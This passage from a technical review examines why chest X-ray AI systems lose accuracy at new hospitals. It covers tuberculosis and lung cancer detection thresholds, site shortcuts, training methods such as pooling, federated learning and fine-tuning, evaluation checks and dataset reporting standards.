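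*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on chest X-rays of 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. Scores were not comparable between products. At a threshold of 0.5, one product found 89% of the cases and others found fewer than half.

The right threshold also varied between settings for a single product. In the South African survey, CAD4TB, which scores from 0 to 100, needed a threshold of 3 to find 90% of the cases. In an earlier evaluation of the same version on triage patients, the threshold was 50, which would have found only 64% of the South African cases. Prevalence doesn't affect sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so it can't by itself explain this difference or the Thai system's loss of sensitivity at outside hospitals. The South African survey screened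 people for tuberculosis, and 57% of those with the disease reported no symptoms, so many of them probably had milder disease than patients who come to a clinic.

Results for qXR, another widely used product, show how much the setting matters:

| People screened | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African survey, no past tuberculosis | 0.14 | 90% | 66% |
| South African survey, past tuberculosis | 0.34 | 90% | 33% |
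| Ugandan communities | 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| Ugandan communities | 0.5 | 79% | 95% |
| Advanced-HIV clinic, Mozambique | 0.5 | 50% | 92% |

Healed tuberculosis leaves scars that look like active disease on an X-ray. Even with a separate, higher threshold for South Africans who had recovered from tuberculosis, two-thirds of those without active disease would have been sent for a test.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports the Ugandan figures, which come from screening 52,835 people in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. Specificity was high partly because most of these people were healthy, whereas everyone in the South African sample had symptoms or an abnormal film. People who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum, so Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If 0.3% did,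 sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would drop from 79% to 66%.

In the same study, tuberculosis turned up in 1.2% of the men and 0.3% of the women. Because of this difference in prior odds, a man with a score of 0.52 had about the same risk as a woman with a score of 0.81. Using separate thresholds by age and sex made the rule more complicated but raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

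In Mozambique, the clinic used the national threshold of 0.5. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that doctors there diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of 238 patients, and the software had flagged only 58 of those 116. About a third of the patients it did not flag had the disease. These figures are less certain than the South African ones because a laboratory had confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, according to *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Advanced HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray, so a negative result at this clinic is a poor reason to withhold a test.

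In a study of hospital inpatients in Lima that Chen and colleagues describe, qXR found about 91% of cases, but its specificity was only 32% to 44%, probably because many of the patients had other lung diseases.

Sensitivity at the same cutoff can also differ between countries. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* combined CAD4TB with a blood test and used the same cutoffs everywhere. Sensitivity was 62% in the Philippines (confidence interval 42% to 79%) and 100% in India (85% to 100%). The Philippine estimate is based on 29 cases, but the two intervals do not overlap.

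A software update can make a threshold unsuitable even if the patients stay the same. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of Lunit's program in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold with the new version cut specificity from 46% to 23%.

### The World Health Organization's advice

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended tuberculosis detection software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. Its guideline sets no universal threshold. WHO found that accuracy varied substantially between settings even with the same program and threshold, and it calls local calibration essential for each program, setting and population. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the products that year after an independent assessment and repeated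 that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. Chen and colleagues note that WHO's 2025 statement doesn't set a universal threshold either.

A programme first chooses the sensitivity it wants, then finds the threshold that achieves it on local X-rays, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review. WHO helped to produce a toolkit for this, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Qin and colleagues followed it and calculated that they needed at least 138 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. A programme that found cases at the same rate as Sung and colleagues did in Uganda would have to screen about 19,000 people to find that many. It would also have to test some people with low scores to learn how many cases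 the threshold misses.

Few programmes have the resources for that, so some choose a threshold based on how many tests their laboratories can handle. In Manila, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues screened 14,739 people and found 633 with tuberculosis (*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, 2026). They set the threshold using the referral rate, the number of cases found and the testing capacity. This keeps the laboratory's workload manageable but leaves the sensitivity unknown.

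Chen and colleagues report that, in another Philippine project, raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 25% to 42%, but also increased the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10%. Both figures for missed cases are probably too low, because the project tested few people with negative films.

### Looking for a very rare disease

Lung cancer is much rarer on routine films than tuberculosis is in these programmes. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study in which software read 494,688 films taken for any reason at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Radiologists reviewed the films, and 4,288 examinations went to follow-up. Doctors diagnosed 209 new cancers, or 0.42 for every 1,000 films.

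Follow-up led to a new cancer diagnosis in 4.9% of the selected examinations. Some of the other 4,079 were of people whose cancers doctors already knew about, so at most 4,079 false alarms reached patients. If everyone selected had one CT scan, that would be about 20 scans for each new cancer found.

These 4,079 examinations are 0.8% of the films without a new cancer, so the software and the radiologists together had a specificity of at least 99.2%. Yet 19 in 20 follow-ups found no new cancer. At a sensitivity of 80%, specificity would have to be about 99.97% for half of the follow-ups to find a new cancer.

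The software on its own almost certainly flagged far more films, since the 4,288 are what remained after review. A program with hChestXR's 89% specificity for nodules would wrongly flag about 54,000 of these films, or 260 for each cancer found. At 95% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 25,000. hChestXR's figure comes from patients ill enough to need a CT scan, so specificity on routine films may well be higher. Either way, radiologists have to look again at every flagged film.

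The number of cancers the software missed is unknown, because patients whose films looked clear had no follow-up scan, but it could be large. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, reports that the sensitivity of seven makers' products for lung cancer ranged from 21% to 78% in the same group of patients. The central European study also had no comparison group, so some of the 209 cancers might have been found without the software. Its presenter, Daniel Kvak, is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague company that sells such software.

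Each false alarm also takes up a CT appointment that another patient may need. A trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five British hospitals found that using AI to put suspicious films first in the queue did not speed up lung cancer treatment, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it. Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, said the delay came after the X-ray was reported, while patients waited for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists.

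## Training methods meant to carry over to new hospitals

A hospital can reset a threshold or correct predicted risks after a network is trained, but neither step helps if the network has learned the wrong clues. Researchers have therefore tried to change what networks learn, either by training them on films from more hospitals or by penalising them for relying on clues to where a film was taken.

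### Adding a second hospital

A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals should depend less on the peculiarities of either hospital's patients and machines. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH films had the highest AUC at Indiana, a third site.

Compton and colleagues tested pooling on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with nine labels: seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one, which gave 108 comparisons. They tested both networks on films from both hospitals. This should have favored pooling, because the added films came from one of the test hospitals.

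They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the well at each hospital, and recorded accuracy in the group where the network did worst. Adding training data from a second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When they cut the pooled data to the size of the single-hospital dataset, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling comes from having more X-rays.

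Unequal pneumonia prevalence explains much of the harm. In their data, 6.8% of 243,000 MIMIC-CXR films show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% of 113,000 NIH films. After pooling, 92% of the pneumonia films come from MIMIC-CXR, which was collected in Boston, but only 67% of the other films do. By the earlier formula, the hospital alone then predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.62, a clue that neither collection contained before pooling.

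The harm was usually greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding a hospital nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but rarely did for pneumonia, perhaps because a network relies less on clues about the hospital when the disease is easy to see.

The operating threshold may account for part of the loss. Compton and colleagues' networks had two outputs, "disease" and "no disease", and such networks normally choose the higher one, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. When a disease is rare, few films have a predicted risk that high. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16, which suggests that the networks missed most of the sick patients in some group. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the predicted risks further, so the network can miss more patients even if it ranks patients by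 risk as well as before. But a threshold effect alone would lower accuracy for sick patients at both hospitals, and in 37 of the 47 cases the errors followed the shortcut pattern instead.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes the same trade-off in healthcare data more generally, where extra sources add examples but also make the data less representative of the patients the model will be used on.

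### Balancing prevalence

If unequal prevalence creates the clue, making prevalence equal should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding films without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. Matching Boston's 6.8% pneumonia prevalence would mean keeping the NIH collection's 1,480 or so pneumonia films and about 20,200 of the others, and discarding 81% of the collection.

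| Effect of adding a second hospital | Comparisons | Better after balancing than without it | Worse after balancing than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered worst-group accuracy | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| Raised worst-group accuracy | 61 | 35 | 26 |

Balancing nearly always helped where pooling had hurt performance, but in 14 of those 47 comparisons the network trained on one hospital was still better. Where pooling had already helped, balancing often made performance worse, probably because it discarded useful X-rays. The share of all comparisons in which training on two hospitals did worse than training on one fell from 43% to 27%, and to 16% when the researchers also held the number of X-rays constant. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' prevalences were far apart, which is also when it discards the most X-rays.

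Recognising the hospital can improve a network's predictions even when prevalence is equal. In the previous section's bell-curve example, pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, but a score of 2.5 meant a 69% risk at the one with advanced cases and a 45% risk at the one with early cases. A network that learned to use this difference would also apply it at a third hospital, where it might not hold.

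### Penalising site clues

Instead of discarding films, researchers can change the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels, over all films. Suppose two networks have these losses at two equally large hospitals:

| | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
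| Network Q | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |

Ordinary training favours P, which has the lower average. Group-robust training minimises the loss at the worst hospital, so it favours Q (0.44 against 0.50). A variance penalty adds a cost for unequal losses:

objective = average of R₁, …, R_H + λ × variance of R₁, …, R_H

Here R_h is the loss at hospital h, H is the number of training hospitals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, P scores 0.50 and Q scores 0.431, so training favours Q. Below about λ = 3, it favours P. The method assumes that real signs of disease work at every hospital, whereas a clue that works at one and fails at another makes the losses unequal. Invariant risk minimisation, a related method, penalises a network if fitting a separate final layer to the shared features would lower the loss at any hospital.

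In the example, Q performs more evenly across hospitals than P mainly because it does worse at hospital A. A hospital's loss can also be high because its labels are unreliable, and group-robust training then concentrates on fitting the worst labels. The larger problem is that the loss that matters is the highest one at any hospital that might use the network, and nobody can calculate it without films from all of them.

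Adversarial training removes site information more directly. A second network learns to predict the hospital from the first network's embedding, while the first learns to detect disease and to make that prediction as hard as possible. These two goals conflict when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's are labeled positive for pneumonia, so the output of a perfect pneumonia detector would by itself separate the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.67. Removing all site information would therefore also remove some of the information about pneumonia. A conditional version reduces the conflict by comparing hospitals only among patients with the same label.

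*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such methods with ordinary training, using MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for training and PadChest for testing. The table gives the AUCs for five of the training methods and for ordinary networks whose training included PadChest films.

| Training | Eight labels, average | Pneumonia alone |
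|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Group-robust | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| Variance penalty | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| Matching the embeddings' means and covariances | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| Ordinary, PadChest films only | 0.894 | 0.841 |
| Ordinary, all collections including PadChest | 0.900 | 0.812 |

None of the methods beat ordinary training on both tasks. Matching embeddings did best on pneumonia, with an AUC 0.038 higher than ordinary training, but that gain is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training's AUC over five repeats (0.053). Two methods not shown in the table did much worse, with pneumonia AUCs of 0.64 and 0.60. Training on PadChest's own X-rays raised the pneumonia AUC by 0.123, about three times the gain from matching embeddings.

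Zhang and colleagues also planted a false clue in intensive-care records used to predict which patients would die. The clue matched the outcome for about 90% of training patients but only 10% of test patients. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best special method reached 0.400. A network that was not given the clue scored 0.879. When the clue was weaker, the special methods had little or no advantage over ordinary training.

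*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) directly tests removing site information from chest X-ray networks. The researchers pretrained an encoder on unlabelled films from two collections, froze it, and trained a pneumonia classifier on labelled films from one. Pretraining on more than one collection raised the AUC on a held-out collection by about 0.095. Adversarial training made the source harder to identify from the embedding, but it improved the AUC only under some shifts.

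The gain of 0.095 may overstate how well the network would do at a new hospital, because only the runs that held out CheXpert tested it on films from an unfamiliar one. The other two collections were ChestX-ray14 and the Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia set, which takes its films from ChestX-ray14.

### Corrections that work only at home

A network can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether correcting these shortcuts at one hospital also corrects them at others. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients, and six training methods with different settings. The methods included ordinary, group-robust and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, the adversary guessed the patient's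 group instead of the hospital.

The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. Group-robust and adversarial training could close this gap on MIMIC-CXR with a similar AUC, but some of the fairer networks had worse calibration or average precision.

The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections. A network with a high AUC on its original collection usually had a high AUC on the others, but a small gap between patient groups on the original did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, the networks that were fairer on their original collection tended to be less fair on the others. In three more, the link between fairness on the original collection and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

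One network trained to recognise normal films on CheXpert, Stanford's dataset, wrongly called ill men and ill women normal at almost the same rate there (a difference of 0.1 percentage points). On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that the Stanford results would not have revealed.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network when only data from the training hospital are available. Among networks with a satisfactory AUC, choosing the one whose embedding contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between patient groups at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Of the six methods, adversarial training led to the smallest gaps at other hospitals.

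The P values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but there were only 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient group. A rank test on 42 results per method can't produce so small a value, so the test was probably run on the 1,000 resampled averages. The direction of the result is therefore more informative than the P values. The result concerns fairness between patient groups, so it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that special training rarely raises the AUC at a new hospital.

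### Making the films look alike

Image harmonisation changes the films instead of the training objective. The simplest form gives every film the same size, brightness range and contrast. More elaborate forms use a network to redraw one hospital's films in the style of another's. Either can help with acquisition shift, but neither corrects labels nor removes differences between patient populations.

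Giving all films the same size and pixel scale leaves much of the information that identifies their source. Compton and colleagues resized every film to 224 by 224 pixels and normalised them all the same way, yet a network could still often identify the source from an 8-by-8-pixel square. Cohen and colleagues also standardised film size and pixel scale, and results for infiltration and pneumonia still varied widely between hospitals.

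Stronger harmonisation can remove signs of disease from the images. Fluid and consolidation make lungs paler, so a hospital with sicker patients has paler films on average. A method that matched the average brightness of two hospitals would darken the sicker hospital's films, even though the difference came from its patients, not its machines. To avoid this, researchers would have to match films from patients with similar illness, or use a test object X-rayed on both machines.

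### Federated training

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing films. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own films and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. If the server averaged after every training step and gave each hospital a suitable share of the average, the result would match training on the pooled films. Federated training therefore avoids the need to share films, but on its own it can still reward the network for using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

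*Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) uses BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical publications. Each site trained only small add-on matrices containing about 0.25% of the network's parameters. The table gives AUCs averaged over five findings.

| Test films | Trained on the same collection | Best network trained on one collection | Federated | Pooled |
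|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| CheXpert | 0.636 | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.685 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.885 |
| PadChest | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| Mean | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.812 |

Poudel and colleagues compare the federated mean of 0.802 with 0.776, the mean of the best single network across all four test sets. A more natural comparison for a hospital is with a network trained on its own films, and those networks average 0.781. The gain over these local networks comes entirely from CheXpert. On the other three collections, federated training was slightly worse on average.

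The CheXpert network was also unusually weak. It had the most training films (153,182) but reached an AUC of only 0.636 on its own test set, far below the roughly 0.8 that other teams have reported on CheXpert with different labels. The VinDr-CXR network averaged higher across the four test sets (0.740 against 0.618), although it had only 12,000 training films. In a single merge of the four networks, weighting each site by its number of films did worse than weighting the sites equally (0.743 against 0.781).

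The way the server averages the add-ons also affects performance. Each add-on is a product of two matrices, and averaging the matrices separately before multiplying them generally gives a different result from averaging the products. For example, using single numbers in place of matrices, if one hospital learned 1 × 1 and another learned (−1) × (−1), both made a change of 1, but averaging the factors separately gives 0 × 0 = 0. Averaging the factors gave a mean AUC of 0.684, no better than the untrained network's 0.687, while averaging the products gave 0.781.

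Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, also found that hospitals benefit unequally from federated training. They trained models to recognise pneumonia and normal films on about 326,000 films from five collections, one of them from children. Compared with local training, federated training raised the mean AUC from 0.912 to 0.937 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.692 to 0.715 on ChestX-ray14. It lowered the mean AUC on CheXpert from 0.810 to 0.793, entirely because the AUC for pneumonia fell.

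They attribute the difference partly to dataset size, but ChestX-ray14 had almost as many training films as PadChest (86,524 and 88,480), and PadChest did not gain. Starting federated training from DINOv2, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, recovered part of the loss on CheXpert and raised the AUC on children's films to 0.786, compared with 0.767 for local training. The study did not report results for local networks that started from the same weights, so some or all of this improvement could come from DINOv2 rather than federated training.

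Two studies of federated training tested models on X-rays from the hospitals that took part. Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, compared local and federated training on 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, and tested the models on X-rays from the institutions where they were trained and from others. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) found that federated training did better than single-site training on other hospitals' X-rays.

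*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* describes an earlier collaboration of 20 institutes, which reported a 38% gain in generalisability over local models. The model predicted COVID-19 patients' need for oxygen from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results, so the gain can't be credited to the images alone.

*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a test of software for federated training on medical data, provides the best evidence that the number of sites matters. At 26 clinics that had supplied no training data, the federated model's gain in AUC grew from 0.041 with three participating sites to 0.097 with 50. Each new site also added data, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the variety of sites and how much from the larger dataset. The result also may not carry over to chest X-rays.

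### Larger pretrained models and sharper images

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested higher resolution in their DINOv3 study, where external losses were small. Training on images of 512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised the external AUC by 0.008 to 0.015, but it raised the internal AUC by about as much, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

| Best network design | Internal AUC, 224 pixels | External AUC, 224 pixels | Internal AUC, 512 pixels | External AUC, 512 pixels |
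|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on ChestX-ray14 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.783 |
| Tested on CheXpert | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.807 |

Higher-resolution images improve a network's performance both at its training hospital and elsewhere, probably because small nodules and fine edges are easier to see. They do not make the network less dependent on its training hospital. Raising the resolution further, to 1,024 pixels, increased the internal AUC significantly in only 2 of 15 comparisons and made each pass through the data take about six times as long.

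Better starting weights helped by a similar amount. At 512 pixels, starting from DINOv3 weights instead of the standard ImageNet weights raised the external AUC by about 0.01. A larger network did not make up for less training on X-rays. A DINOv3 network with seven billion parameters, kept frozen except for a small classifier, had an AUC of 0.777 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 0.823 for a network of under 90 million parameters that the researchers had trained fully on that collection.

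DINOv3's advantage also depended on label quality. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels in VinDr-CXR, DINOv3's AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.779, while that of a network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.864 to 0.807. A hospital with poor labels could therefore lose the benefit of a better pretrained model.

### Training further on local films

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on films from the hospital that will use it. *X-TRA* (2023), which describes a system that looks up similar cases while reading a film, calls fine-tuning the most practical way to handle differences between chest X-ray collections. *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* recommends testing a model on outside data, fine-tuning it on local films, or both before using it. Its main network had an AUC of 0.95 on children's films from Guangzhou, where its training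 films came from, but 0.75 on 1,000 films from the Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia set.

Local training matters most where patients differ sharply from those in the public collections. *The Case for Local AI Development* makes this argument for former miners in southern Africa, many of whom have been exposed to tuberculosis and to the mine dust that causes silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. It warns that imported software can fail on such a population and that marginalised groups are usually harmed most. Zhang and colleagues' results also support local training, since a network trained on PadChest films did far better on PadChest than any network trained elsewhere.

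Cohen and colleagues oppose fine-tuning because they suspect it mainly teaches a network the hospital's labelling habits, which may not match what the films show. They suggest instead treating each output as a concept tied to its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia", and showing doctors several models' answers along with the source of each.

Fine-tuning could mislead, as in a hypothetical hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have enlarged hearts. Sixty of those 100 have a pacemaker and a long-known heart condition, so the radiologists never mention their hearts in the reports. Because the labels come from the reports, only the other 40 are labeled positive.

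| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 40 newly found enlarged hearts | 36 | 36 |
| Flagged, 60 known enlarged hearts | 54 | 0 |
| Flagged, 900 normal hearts | 45 | 45 |
| Specificity, judged by the reports | 90% | 95% |
| Sensitivity for all enlarged hearts | 90% | 36% |

After fine-tuning, the network no longer flags enlarged hearts in patients with pacemakers. Its performance has improved when measured against the hospital's own labels, because its sensitivity for the 40 labelled cases is still 90% and it produces fewer apparent false alarms. At a hospital where radiologists mention every enlarged heart, it would miss most of them.

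Fine-tuning can still be appropriate. A doctor who already knows about the 60 patients may prefer a network that flags only new findings, in which case the hospital wants the network to learn its local habit. The network can also learn useful information about the hospital's machines and patients from its films.

The objection is much weaker when the labels don't come from routine reports. A tuberculosis programme can fine-tune on laboratory results, and a hospital can have several radiologists label a set of films without seeing the reports. Where such labels are scarce, it may be safer to adjust only the threshold. Chamveha and colleagues attribute their system's loss of sensitivity at the 13 Thai hospitals mainly to a threshold chosen at Siriraj. A new threshold for those hospitals would catch missed cases but cause more false alarms. It would not change how the system ranks patients,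 so the fivefold rise in wrongly ordered pairs of patients would remain.

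## Testing models and documenting datasets so that site effects show

Whichever training method they choose, researchers need to know how much accuracy their model loses at a new hospital and why. Six checks help answer this, though each misses something.

### Six checks on a model

Researchers leave out every film from one hospital, train the model on films from the others, and set the operating threshold on those training hospitals' films. They then test the model once on the films they left out, and repeat the process for each hospital. This test measures the total drop in performance at a new hospital and detects reliance on clues that work only at the training hospitals. It does not detect reliance on clues that work nearly everywhere, such as chest drains, or identify the cause of a drop. It also fails if the test hospital isn't new, as when researchers train on ChestX-ray14 and test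 on the Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia set, which reuses ChestX-ray14 films.

Researchers can test for site effects by training a classifier to identify the hospital that each film came from. If it does no better than guessing, the films probably contain no clue to the hospital that a similar network could use as a shortcut. Classifiers almost always beat guessing on public collections, but a high score shows only that such a clue is available. Removing a suspected clue and testing again is more informative. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify the projection of each film. The network trained on unaltered films did significantly worse when they removed the printed text. Networks trained on films without text did well whichever way the researchers hid it.

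The third check calculates how well the hospital and the unit predict the finding without the image. For two hospitals, the earlier formula gives the AUC. For several units, the researchers rank the units by prevalence and count pairs. Here is an invented hospital:

| Unit | Films | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Emergency department | 400 | 40 | 360 |
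| Clinics | 300 | 6 | 294 |

The 136 films with pneumonia and the 864 without it form 117,504 pairs with one film of each kind. A program that scores films by unit alone orders 70,620 of these pairs correctly and ties on 35,064, for an AUC of 0.75. A diagnostic model with an AUC of 0.80 on these films may therefore have learned little about lungs. Only 30% of the pairs come from the same unit, so a model that ordered 88.5% of the other pairs correctly would reach 0.80 with only 60% of the same-unit pairs right. Researchers should report the AUC for same-unit pairs beside the overall AUC. A gap between the two doesn't prove that the model uses the unit as a clue, since ward patients are sicker and a good model would also give them higher scores. The check also misses clues within a unit, such as two makes of machine on one ward.

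Breaking down the results by unit, view, severity and treatment shows which groups of patients the model performs poorly on. The Munich researchers found the drain problem this way. But the groups become small, which makes the estimates less precise. If a model finds 16 of 20 small pneumothoraces, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Someone also has to grade severity, because routine reports rarely record it consistently.

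Testing on consecutive patients keeps disease as common as it is in practice and includes the awkward films that a selected test set leaves out. The Moscow government tried this on a large scale in 2020, according to *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis*. Competing programs had to process the routine films of 178 centres for a month in near real time. The organisers supplied no labelled films for training, to prevent anyone from tuning a program to particular hospitals. The only entry test used two sets of 100 films.

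Consecutive testing requires many readings when a finding is uncommon. Suppose 2% of patients have the disease, so 5,000 films contain 100 cases, and the model flags 300 films. Radiologists can read all 300 and a random tenth of the other 4,700, which means 770 readings instead of 5,000. Each missed case in the sample counts as ten. If the model missed 20 cases, the sample would contain two on average, but it could easily contain none or four. This method therefore gives a poor estimate of missed disease, although it estimates false alarms well.

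The last check is to repeat the external test at several hospitals and report each result separately. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then tested both on films from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches, while the transformer compares patches across the whole film. On the eight findings that ChestX-ray14 shares with the Stanford data, the convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings that could be matched with the Hanoi data, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The transformer's scores also fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi.

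A team would have reported a loss if it had only the Stanford films and a gain if it had only the Hanoi films. Chapagai and colleagues credit the gain to cleaner labels, because five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label. But the Hanoi films are also all PA, whereas 84% of the Stanford films with a recorded view are AP. Where hospitals keep enough patient data, the case-mix benchmark can estimate how much of each change comes from differences in the patients. Even several sites are not a representative sample if they are all large city hospitals that publish data.

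### What a dataset's record should state

These checks require a record of where the films came from. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* points out that the makers of a dataset often can't remove the limits of its original setting, but they can describe them. For chest X-rays, seven facts would let someone outside the hospital judge most of the effects in the earlier sections. The table compares these facts with the published record of MIMIC-CXR, one of the better-documented collections.

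| What to state | MIMIC-CXR's record |
|---|---|
| Type of hospital | Names Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston |
| Units that took the films | Any unit, but no unit listed for each film |
| Route of entry | At least one chest X-ray in the emergency department, 2011–2016 |
| Inclusion rules | All chest films of those patients from those years; reports in the test set chosen so that every finding appears |
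| Share of portable films | 126,292 portable AP images, a third of the collection |
| Machines | Not in the image information that comes with the JPG version |
| How labels were made | Two programs that read the reports, both with published rules |

The record covers most of the list but omits the hospital unit. That is an important gap, and it probably adds to the confusion over whether these are intensive-care films.

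Other collections leave out more. Chapagai and colleagues report that the Hanoi test set has no patient identifiers, and that its files give the patient's age for only 468 of the 3,000 films and the sex for 1,254. With so few ages recorded, nobody can check whether an older population explains a change in accuracy on that set.

The header fields used to document a dataset can also be missing or wrong. Selby and colleagues found that the description in X-ray file headers named the projection in only 12,580 of 22,274 files (56.5%), and in 364 of those it would have mislabeled a side view as frontal. Dataset makers who count AP films from the headers should check a sample of the images by eye.

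### What the standards ask about setting and site

Existing guidance covers parts of model testing and dataset documentation. STANDING Together makes 29 recommendations about health datasets, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*). TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers about models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). STARD-AI is a checklist for papers about diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). CLAIM covers medical imaging, and its latest update is summarised in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024).

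| Standard | Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | 1.1d, 1.1e | Where the data arose, why the makers chose that source, how they sampled it and how sampling may have changed the mix |
| STANDING Together | 1.3d, 1.3f | Bias from machines and processing; who chose the labels and how they produced them |
| STANDING Together | 2.3b | How the dataset's purpose differs from the model's intended use |
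| TRIPOD+AI | 6a | The type of care, and the "number and location of centres" |
| TRIPOD+AI | 16 | Differences in setting, eligibility and outcome between training and test data |
| TRIPOD+AI | 23b | Differences in performance between hospitals, "if examined" |
| STARD-AI | 8–10 | How, where and when patients entered the study, and whether they were consecutive |
| STARD-AI | 26a, 26b | The severity of disease in the cases, and the other diagnoses among the controls |
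| STARD-AI | 29 | How an external test set differs from the training data |
| CLAIM | 13 | How the images were taken |

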